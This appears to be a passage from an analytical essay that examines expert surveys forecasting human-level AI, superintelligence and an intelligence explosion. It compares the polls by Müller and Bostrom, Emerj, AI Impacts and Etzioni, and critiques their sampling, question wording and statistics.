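| Most cited | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The overall 50% date of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The AGI group has a large effect on the overall result because nearly two thirds of its members replied, compared with a tenth of the Greek researchers. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford ones, so people in the first two groups knew who was asking. The 170 replies may come from fewer than 170 people, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each.

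Two respondents ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven for a 50% chance and 28, or 16.5% of those who replied, for a 90% chance. That share is close to the one in 2011, when five out of 35 gave no year for a 90% chance. If the medians leave these answers out, as the paper's wording suggests, counting them as the latest answers would move the overall 90% date past 2075.

### From HLMI to superintelligence

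The four groups' 50% dates for HLMI lie within ten years of one another, but the groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The median probability that superintelligence would follow within thirty years was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most cited authors. This disagreement matters more to anyone interested in a singularity than the one over dates, because HLMI need not lead to a singularity.

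The AGI group gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2065 and superintelligence a 90% chance within thirty years of HLMI. Multiplying these probabilities gives a rough estimate of at least 81% for superintelligence by 2095. The same calculation for the most cited authors gives at least 45% by 2100. Medians of separate questions do not strictly multiply, so the exact figures mean little, but the two groups' estimates for superintelligence differ widely even though their HLMI dates are similar.

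Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence in less than thirty years. This is a fair description of the AGI group's views but a poor one of the most cited authors' views, since at least half of them gave this a probability of 50% or lower. Few people in any group expected a sudden jump, and even the AGI group's median probability for the first two years was 15%.

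### What they expected to get there

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches on a list might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose several. They hoped this question would make people think about what developing HLMI involved.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
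| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| None, now or later | 17.8% |

No approach got support from more than half of the respondents. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together underlie today's large language models, each got less than 40%. Almost a third thought the main contributors might include something not yet discovered, which makes a precise date hard to justify. Whole brain emulation divided the groups most sharply, since 46% of the AGI group chose it and none of the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

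The last row does not fit the dates. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", and anyone who meant that literally should also have ticked "never" for a 10% chance, but only two people did. Some of the others may have left the dates blank, or used the option to express a milder doubt. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke complained that the questionnaire lacked an option for people who doubted that the aim would ever be achieved, and another for those convinced that it wouldn't be. His comments are among those Müller and Bostrom collected, published in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*.

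### Dreyfus's refusal

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", he wrote. He thought that even formulating the questions was biased, and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided because it ignored the failure of all work in AI so far.

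If others stayed silent for the same reason, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom had foreseen this, and their invitation urged people to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. They also picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Of the three who answered, the one from Thessaloniki gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median, and the two highly cited authors came out 25 years earlier than their group's. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

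The check is even weaker than its size suggests, because 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, and a person who shared Dreyfus's view would have been among the last to answer a second request. Among the most cited authors, about 15 of the 29 who replied named 2050 or earlier for a 50% chance. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from about 15%, if the other 71 would all have named a later year or "never", to about 86%, if they would all have named 2050 or earlier. Neither extreme is plausible, but three extra replies do little to narrow the range.

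Some sceptics did reply, and objected in the comments. Mark Bishop, who expected the sample to be over-optimistic, could imagine a machine mastering several narrow professions but thought it impossible for any machine to master most professions at once, so he had to answer "never". Another respondent wondered whether machines built for single professions would count, in which case the target might already have been reached. Rolf Pfeifer expected the professions to have changed completely by the time anything like HLMI existed.

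The comments also contain the poll's only explicit mention of an unplanned origin. Robert Wenzel, who had attended AI conferences since the 1990s and built a system of his own, had seen many teams try to create AGI without significant progress. He concluded that it could come about more or less by accident, and that an outsider would probably create it. Tom Dietterich also doubted a deliberate project, because he saw no incentive for anyone to build an HLMI with broad powers to act, but Stuart Russell expected economic and military pressure to speed up progress. As in 2011, the poll had no question about intention, so these comments don't show how common each view was.

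### Klein's poll and the AGI-09 survey

Two earlier polls had produced similar dates. In one, a 2007 online poll, the futurist Bruce Klein asked, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" The respondents were "friends" of an unspecified kind, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*.

The other was the survey that asked for separate dates for AI to pass a school exam, pass the Turing test and do Nobel-worthy research. It was held at AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009. Its participants were fewer but far more specialised, and all but four were active AI researchers. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that the participants disagreed about which milestone would come first. Some expected Nobel-quality science before the Turing test, because a machine that passes as human must also imitate human failings. The participants did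 agree that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones.

| Poll | Answers | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Turing test | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions | 2040 |

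The AGI-09 survey also asked participants to give their dates again on the assumption that AGI research received $100 billion a year, and most moved them by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several feared that so much money would slow the field by drawing researchers into administration. If they were right, a government that tried to bring about AGI could do little to speed it up. However, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that a typing error sometimes changed the sum to $1 billion, so not all participants were considering the same scenario.

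The four median dates are not fully independent, because the polls drew on overlapping groups of people. Müller and Bostrom noted that many people at the 2011 conference had also attended AGI-09, and their own largest group came from later conferences in the same series. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), suggested that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". The best evidence that the dates were not peculiar to that circle comes from the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, most of whom probably did not know Müller and Bostrom. Both groups gave a median date of 2050, but nine in ten of the Greek researchers and seven in ten of the most cited authors did not reply.

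## Emerj's survey of 32 researchers on when and how

Unlike Müller and Bostrom's poll, a smaller survey that did use the word "singularity" suggests that people's opinions about the route and the date are linked. Emerj, a market-research firm that covers AI for business readers, asked 32 researchers both when the singularity would occur and how. Those who expected gradual progress gave much later dates than the others. The firm published the results without peer review in six web articles, starting with *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*

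### Who answered, and when

Emerj defined the singularity as a hypothetical event in which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. The definition leaves out Good's feedback loop and doesn't specify what machines must surpass humans at, or by how much. One respondent could therefore have given a date for the first AGI, and another a date for a superintelligence that arrives decades after it.

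Emerj did not explain how it chose the 32 people or how many others it approached, but it seems to have returned mainly to people it already knew. In 2015, it had asked 33 researchers when AI would become conscious. The singularity articles quote 32 people by name, and 22 of them are also on Emerj's list of respondents to that earlier poll. Some of the 33 were guests Emerj had interviewed before, according to *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?*

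Emerj described the 32 as PhD researchers, almost all in AI. They included the economist Robin Hanson and James Hughes, who had reported on the IEET's audience surveys. They also included outspoken sceptics, such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the AI pioneer Roger Schank.

AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?*, a technology research firm's summary of such forecasts, dates the survey to 2019 and describes its subject as "AGI timing", but 2019 is the year Emerj published the results. *The Singularity Called* (2019), a blog post of 18 February, says Emerj's Dylan Azulay had "just published" them. In an answer that Emerj published in *The Role of Business and Government Leaders in Guiding Post-Human Intelligence*, Sean Holden, a lecturer in machine learning at Cambridge, cited a "recent" Royal Society report on machine learning and the British government's eight principles for vehicle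 cybersecurity. Both came out in 2017, the second in August. Holden therefore answered between August 2017 and February 2019, and the other respondents probably did so at about the same time.

### The dates

Emerj reported that 45% of respondents expected the singularity before 2060, 34% expected it after 2060, and 21% thought it unlikely ever to occur. The largest group, 24%, chose the period from 2036 to 2060, and 62% expected it before 2100.

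Emerj did not publish head counts, but 29 is the only total up to 32 that fits these percentages, so three of the researchers apparently gave no usable date.

| Period | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2035 | 21% | 6 |
| 2036–2060 | 24% | 7 |
| 2061–2100 | 17% | 5 |
| After 2100 | 17% | 5 |
| Unlikely ever | 21% | 6 |

Each of the 29 respondents accounts for about 3.4 percentage points. If one of the 13 who chose a date before 2060 had chosen a later one, the result would have been 41% before and 38% after. If two more had chosen a date before 2060, that group would have been a majority, at 52%. Even if the 29 had been a random sample of AI researchers, which they weren't, the 95% confidence interval for the 45% would run from about 28% to 62%.

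Emerj ended its article by pointing to 2036–2060, its largest group, as the period on which several forecasts agreed. That group had only seven members, one more than the group for the preceding period. The preceding period was also shorter, at 15 years rather than 25, so it received more answers per year. With different boundaries, another period could easily have had the most answers.

### How the "never" answers move the median

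In Emerj's survey, 13 out of 29 respondents (45%) expected the singularity before 2060, 10 (34%) chose a later date, and 6 (21%) doubted that it would ever occur. Excluding the doubters raises the share who expected it before 2060 to 13 out of 23, or 57%.

The median also depends on whether the doubters are counted. Among the 23 people who gave a date, the middle answer is the 12th, which falls between 2036 and 2060. If the doubters are included and placed last, there are 29 answers and the middle one is the 15th. Only 13 people chose a date before 2060, so the median then falls between 2061 and 2100.

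The 57% figure leaves out the doubters, and the group it describes is a minority of all the researchers surveyed. Not all the doubters were certain. Riza Berkan, for example, wrote that scientists "cannot say never" but that a singularity seemed highly unlikely.

Emerj misread Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, and so thought its own respondents expected the singularity sooner. It wrote that half of Müller and Bostrom's participants were 90% sure AGI would not arrive until after 2075, but 2075 was the median year *by* which they gave HLMI a 90% chance. Very roughly, their answers imply that the chance of superintelligence reaches 50% in the last third of the century, which is also when Emerj's median for all respondents falls.

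### The routes

Emerj's respondents described the route to the singularity in their own words, whereas those in the Oxford poll ticked approaches on a list. Emerj then sorted the answers into categories, as it explained in *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, and published two sets of shares. In the broader set, 43% expected AI to develop general reasoning abilities, and 24% expected AI to spread slowly into everything. The finer set had five routes and a category for people who expected no singularity.

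Most of the more detailed shares are consistent with a total of 26 answers. The table combines these shares with the head counts and dates that Emerj gave for each route. The shares for brain-like AI and brain emulation are their head counts divided by 26.

| Route | People | Share | 2021–2035 | 2036–2060 | 2061–2100 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence creep | 8 | 27% | 0 | 1 | up to 3 | 4 |
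| Human-machine merger | 5 | 19% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Brain-like AI | 3 | 12% | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence explosion | 2 | 8% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain emulation | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The other 13 people include the doubters and those whose answers Emerj could not classify. Each person accounts for almost four percentage points, so if one of the five who expected a merger had described an intelligence explosion instead, the merger's share would have fallen from 19% to 15% and the explosion's would have risen from 8% to 12%.

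Emerj uses "intelligence creep" to mean gradual automation and piecemeal improvement. The term covers three answers: AI becomes a normal part of every area of life (15%), AI takes over all tasks (4%), or machine intelligence rises steadily (8%). These add up to 27%, or seven people out of 26, although Emerj counted eight. The firm called the human-machine merger its most popular individual scenario, which is true only because it split intelligence creep into three.

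The reasons for expecting creep were mostly historical and economic. Andras Kornai, a computational linguist, pointed out that hardly anybody noticed when automatic switches replaced telephone operators. He thought the singularity "has already started", but nobody in this category gave a date before 2036, so he must have either dated a later stage of the process or given no date. This is a drawback of asking for the date of an "event". Miguel Martinez expected companies that don't rely on AI to disappear quickly. Holden argued that major technologies arrive through many incremental steps, and that recent advances in AI were small compared with the progress still needed.

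Those who predicted a merger expected people to connect their brains to computers. Helgi Helgason, an AI researcher, argued that people could not guide or even understand events as complex as a singularity without overcoming the limits of human thought and perception. Pieter Mosterman imagined enhanced humans formulating problems for AI systems to solve. Tijn van der Zant thought the singularity would have arrived once the boundaries between natural and artificial intelligence were gone. Such a merger might not count as a singularity under Emerj's definition, in which computers surpass humans.

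Emerj's "neuromorphic" category, for brain-like AI, included respondents who disagreed about how to build it. Peter Voss wanted researchers to move away from machine learning on big data and towards designs modelled on human thought, which would let programs understand and improve themselves. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, expected superintelligence to come from enlarging deep neural networks to the size of the human brain, which was closer to the approach Voss wanted to abandon. Charles Martin expected engineers to copy the brain's functions one at a time and make each far more powerful.

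Only Hanson named whole brain emulation. Emerj placed his date in the 22nd century in one passage and in the 23rd century or later in another. The later date must be right, because the firm also reported that everyone who gave a date between 2101 and 2200 chose intelligence creep.

Two respondents described an intelligence explosion, and both expected it by 2035. Michael Bukatin expected artificial programmers that improve artificial programmers, much like Good's loop. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, thought the cause might be a generally intelligent system that optimises itself for competitive fitness.

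*The Singularity Called*, a reply to the survey, argued that no such explosion can happen because learning depends on feedback from the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could improve by playing against itself, so a faster computer helped it learn faster. A self-driving car has to learn from unexpected events on the road, and a faster computer doesn't make these more frequent. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in driving, but it has less force against Bukatin's version, since a computer can test much of a programmer's work without waiting for events in the outside world.

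The doubters gave different reasons. Schank called the singularity "nonsense". Sharkey expected machines to become ever more intelligent, but in a different direction from humans, who would remain irreplaceable. Berkan objected that there was no evidence for a singularity.

### Why gradual progress went with later dates

One of the eight people who expected intelligence creep gave a date before 2060, compared with eight of the eleven who named another route. If everyone in the intelligence creep group gave a date, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in fifty such surveys.

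The link may still be poor evidence of how long each route would take. Someone who expects the singularity in 2150 will naturally describe small steps, while someone who expects it in 2030 has to imagine something faster, so their answers on when and how may reflect a single belief about speed. Emerj also decided which answers counted as creep, and classifying one or two differently would have noticeably weakened the pattern.

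Emerj also guessed at reasons for the other dates, though it had not asked people why they chose them. It suggested that people gave early dates for brain-like AI because engineers already have a brain to study, and for an explosion because its gains compound. In *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?*, it acknowledged that two answers about an explosion were too few to interpret. In *Should the United Nations Play a Role in Guiding Post-Human Artificial Intelligence?*, it blamed the small sample for another odd result, that two of the three people who expected brain-like AI opposed any role for international bodies.

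### Does any route amount to an unintended onset?

Emerj did not ask whether anyone would bring about the singularity on purpose, and it had no category for accidents. Intelligence creep comes closest to an unintended onset, especially in the answers about AI spreading through work and daily life. In this scenario, companies automate tasks to stay competitive, and the singularity is a by-product of their decisions. *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports that none of the people who expected creep thought AI would unite into a single intelligence. This is consistent with many developers working without a common plan, although the question was about the AI systems, not who would build them.

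But gradual progress can also be deliberate. The two people who expected machine intelligence to rise steadily may have been thinking of laboratories that achieve general AI after decades of working towards it. Holden, who expected incremental steps, wrote elsewhere in the survey that people make machines "with our own purposes in mind" and that the outcome therefore seems up to us. Counting all eight as predicting an unintended onset would misrepresent at least some of them.

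The other routes are just as hard to classify. Engineers might build brain-like AI only to get a better chip, much as a laboratory might emulate a brain for medical reasons. The merger resembles Vinge's third route, on which developers of interfaces don't recognise where their work is leading. But Helgason saw augmentation as a way for humans to stay in control, which is a deliberate aim. Bach added that many goals, "directly or indirectly", are compatible with a system that maximises its fitness. He may have meant that a machine built for some other task could start an explosion, but he did not say so.

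Keith Wiley, a computer scientist, is the only respondent whose published answers mention an unintended AI. He did not believe in a singularity within days or weeks, "such as some unintended AI 'waking up'", and expected AI to rise steadily beyond human levels. He objected to the suddenness and did not say whether anyone would have planned the gradual rise. Berkan also described the transition as gradual and thought that no government or business leader could stop or redirect it, which leaves open whether anyone would intend it. Emerj allowed for an accident when it wrote that progress would probably be slow unless a highly capable general intelligence "is stumbled upon".

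## Large surveys of AI researchers on an intelligence explosion

Only two researchers in Emerj's survey described an intelligence explosion, too few to show what researchers in general think of the idea. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed far more researchers. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of people who publish AI research, asking when machines will outperform humans at everything and how fast technology will advance after that. Between the first survey and the fourth, the forecast date for such machines moved almost two decades earlier. Opinion about what would happen next hardly changed between 2016 and 2023.

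### Who answered

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. The venues for the first two surveys were NeurIPS and ICML, both large machine-learning conferences, according to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 the group added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

| Survey | Venues | Replies | Response rate |
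|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% |

Most of these researchers had no special interest in the singularity, unlike many respondents to the Oxford polls. In 2023, only 7.6% told Grace and colleagues that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

AI Impacts published the fourth survey's results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, but removed 472 people it had invited by mistake. The title therefore gives a smaller number than the table. The answers were more than 18 months old on publication, so they predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

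The survey team also thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. This is a serious gap for questions about an intelligence explosion, since those researchers are best placed to see how much AI research their companies' systems already do.

### From three answers to one curve

Half of the respondents are given three probabilities of HLMI and estimate the year in which each will be reached. The other half are given three years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability of HLMI by each. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The fitted curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, with one adjustable number setting its shape and another setting how far it stretches in time.

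The published 50% date is the year in which the mean of all these curves reaches 50%. The 2023 mean reaches 10% in 2027, but a confident minority could have produced that figure, so a typical researcher may not have seen HLMI by then as a serious possibility.

The gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a belief that HLMI may never exist. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50. The curve 1 − 0.9^(*t*/10), a member of the gamma family, passes through all three points. It reaches 50% after about 66 years and 96% after 300. But this respondent may have believed that HLMI had a 55% chance of never existing, in which case the true curve would level off at 45%. The three answers are consistent with both curves, but the method always produces the one that approaches 100%. This matters most for late dates, where the curve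 extends far beyond the respondent's answers. The method is debatable enough that AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse these forecasts.

The form of the question has an even larger effect. In 2023, respondents who supplied the years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years ahead, at about 2040, while those who supplied the probabilities put it 34 years ahead, at about 2057. AI Impacts had assigned people to the two forms at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from the wording. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and give them equal weight. A different weighting would have moved the published date of 2047.

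### How the dates moved

AI Impacts asked about HLMI in terms of tasks and about "full automation of labor" in terms of occupations. The table gives the 50% dates for both.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Small changes to AI Impacts' code and data cleaning also moved the 2022 figure by a year, from the 2059 first reported to 2060, as Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote.

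The thirteen-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT came out, is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of respondents who had supplied the years, using a test that limits the influence of extreme values, and found that so large a difference would arise about once in ten thousand tries if opinion had not changed. Adding four venues does not explain the drop either, because the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held views very similar to those of the whole group.

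It is less clear what respondents had changed their minds about. In both years AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, forecasts for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. By contrast, the forecast for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Respondents may have become more confident about progress in general without revising their view of particular skills, or they may have seen other tasks as the main obstacles to HLMI.

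Some of the answers are inconsistent. In 2023 the 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, three years later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at *every* task, including mathematical research. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but because they were assigned at random, the groups' averages should still roughly agree.

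### Why occupations came so much later than tasks

The gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in all four surveys, not only the 2023 one. Grace and colleagues suggested two causes besides the differences in instructions and question order. Respondents might picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task. They might also estimate when employers would actually replace everyone, although they were told to consider only whether machines could do the work.

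Thinking about particular jobs may well have made respondents more cautious. After the questions about four specific jobs, they also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named work in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Many were naming work close to their own. They may know better than others how hard it is, or they may underestimate the difficulty of jobs they have never done. AI Impacts could test the effect of thinking about particular jobs by giving some respondents the occupations question first.

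A third estimate is closer to the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues asked people what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area of AI had come since they started working in it. If an area had come a fifth of the way in five years, it would have 20 years to go at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for all occupations. This calculation ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time there. But each projection covers only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

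The timing of an intelligence explosion depends on which of the two dates is used. A rapid takeoff two years after machines outperform humans would come in 2049 by the 2023 survey's date for tasks and in 2118 by its date for occupations. Good's loop could also start before either date, once machines can do AI research. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, by about 2042, five years before their date for HLMI.

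### The three explosion questions

AI Impacts asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways. In the first, respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents then estimated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

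The questionnaire published with AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains the wording of the other two questions, which respondents answered on the assumption that HLMI would exist at some point. One was about the chance that machine intelligence would then dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example tenfold. The other was about the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions, meaning either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. For each question, respondents gave one probability for the first two years after HLMI and another for the first thirty.

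| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | about even (41–60%) | about even | about even |
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility. That is a fair reading if an explosion has to be fast. The 80% probability for a speed-up within thirty years is high, but someone who expects gradual acceleration over that period could give the same answer.

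Giving the argument an even chance of being correct is also different from giving an explosion an even chance of happening. The argument begins with "if", so someone who doubts that AI will ever do nearly all research can still accept it. It also claims only that the loop "could" have this effect, which is easier to agree with than a claim that it will. Both features probably raised the figure. But someone who expects a tenfold speed-up to take seven years would have reason to reject the argument, despite expecting what most people would call an explosion.

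The second and third questions are more useful because respondents gave a probability for the event itself, assuming HLMI. The short-term probabilities are low. The third question comes closest to superintelligence, and its medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty are similar to the 10% and 75% in Müller and Bostrom's poll. But "vastly cheaper" is enough, so a machine no better than a skilled human would count if it cost a hundredth as much. Even with this generous wording, respondents thought the outcome less likely than a dramatic speed-up in technology over both periods. Some of them apparently expected HLMI to accelerate technology without leading quickly to machines far beyond human ability.

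These medians stayed almost the same while the predicted date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier. Progress in AI led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but not to expect a sharper takeoff after it.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much halving each of five inputs would have slowed AI progress over the past decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or improvements in algorithms least. A software-only explosion depends on those last two, because AI systems would take over researchers' work of improving algorithms. If respondents were right, the loop would be weaker than the argument implies until AI also made computing cheaper.

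That inference is tentative. Respondents thought that every input had mattered substantially, and losing half the human researchers is a much smaller change than gaining millions of automated ones. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

### Speed after HLMI, and nothing about intention

The three intelligence explosion questions all concern what happens once machines can do the relevant work. Like the usual questions about dates, they don't cover whether anyone would cause an explosion on purpose.

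The instructions for the date questions excluded intention even more explicitly. Grace and colleagues called a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. For HLMI, the instruction was to "think feasibility, not adoption". The dates are therefore estimates of when somebody *could* build the machine. An intended onset might come later if nobody wanted to build it, and the dates do not cover the chance that somebody would build it by accident while pursuing another goal.

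AI Impacts did ask how concerned respondents were about a powerful AI system whose goals were not set correctly. According to Portfolio, under half of the respondents in December 2024 thought such scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI making false information easier to spread. Developers could intend to create a superhuman machine and still give it the wrong goals by accident, so the question measures how much respondents fear a bad outcome, not whether they expect the singularity to start by accident.

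Respondents to the same survey also chose the pace of progress that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Researchers thus had no shared wish to speed up or slow down progress towards HLMI. This doesn't settle who would start an intelligence explosion, since a single company with enough computers might do so whatever most researchers preferred.

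### How far apart the respondents were

Researchers disagree widely, which the smooth aggregate curves don't show. Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual forecasts behind the mean, and these ranged from near-certainty within a few years to very little chance this century. The band around the mean shows how precisely the survey estimates the group's average, not how much respondents agree. It is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because almost four times as many people took part.

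Where respondents studied accounts for some of the disagreement. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia put the 50% date for HLMI 30 years away, while those with one from North America put it 74 years away. A gap in the same direction appeared in 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. Because the 2016 figures compare Asia only with North America, the gap has not necessarily shrunk from 44 years to 11. Nobody has shown what causes it. Both groups publish at the same conferences and presumably know the same technical results, so technical knowledge alone is unlikely to determine the forecasts.

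Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has concluded that researchers underestimate how much they disagree. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 people how far they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist; 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Given the range of dates, 10% seems surprisingly low. But "not much" could mean five years to one person and thirty to another, and some people in any group are close to the middle. A better test would be to ask respondents to guess the typical researcher's date and compare their guesses with the real median.

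Researchers also disagree about the risk. In the December 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 10%, but the quartiles were 1% and 25%, so a person outside the field cannot treat the median as a consensus. Hanania's conclusion in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field cannot agree on anything goes too far, since 72% of respondents in the same survey wanted more research on AI safety.

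### Missing respondents and Dietterich's objection

Even in the 2023 survey, about 85% of those invited did not take part. When Grace (2024) presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The objection also applies to the questions about an intelligence explosion, because people who think the idea absurd have less reason to spend time on it.

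AI Impacts had tried to prevent this by paying participants and by revealing little about the subject before people agreed to take part. Grace and colleagues also compared response rates between groups of invitees and found that most were similar. They looked for signs that people were skipping particular questions because of their views, and found nothing that would change the results much. More than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

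These checks make a large bias less likely but can't rule one out. Surveyors can see where a non-respondent published, but not what that person thinks about an intelligence explosion. Hiding the subject from invitees also works less well once a survey is famous. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, so some later invitees probably recognised the survey from the sender alone.

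In 2023, 55% of respondents said that public concern about future risks from AI was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This is the best evidence that the sample was not full of enthusiasts alarmed about AI.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) who had also commented on Müller and Bostrom's poll, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. The checks on participation don't address this objection, because even a perfectly representative sample would have faced the same questions.

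The objection has some force against the explosion questions. Two of the three assume HLMI, so respondents who think it impossible must either skip them or answer on a premise they reject. The third presents the argument for an explosion but no counterargument, such as the time that experiments take or the limited supply of chips. The many respondents who had never considered the matter may have found the argument more convincing than they would have with a reply beside it.

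Asking respondents to assume HLMI is still a reasonable way to find out what they think would follow it, but quoting their answers without that assumption is an error. An 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of HLMI does not mean an 80% chance of one by any particular date. A fairer version of the first question would also give half of the respondents an objection to read. AI Impacts already splits its sample this way to test other changes of wording.

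### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016, the year of the first AI Impacts survey, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni ran a much simpler poll. Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Müller and Bostrom's results had made experts seem more worried than they were. He wrote to 193 AAAI fellows, researchers honoured by the association for their work, and 80 replied. They read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and chose when they thought we would achieve it.

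No respondents chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

The results of Etzioni's poll differ less from those of AI Impacts than the title suggests. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years away, and most did not expect vastly better machines to follow quickly. Nearly all could have chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll without contradicting themselves. Whether a date 30 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon depends on what one needs to prepare.

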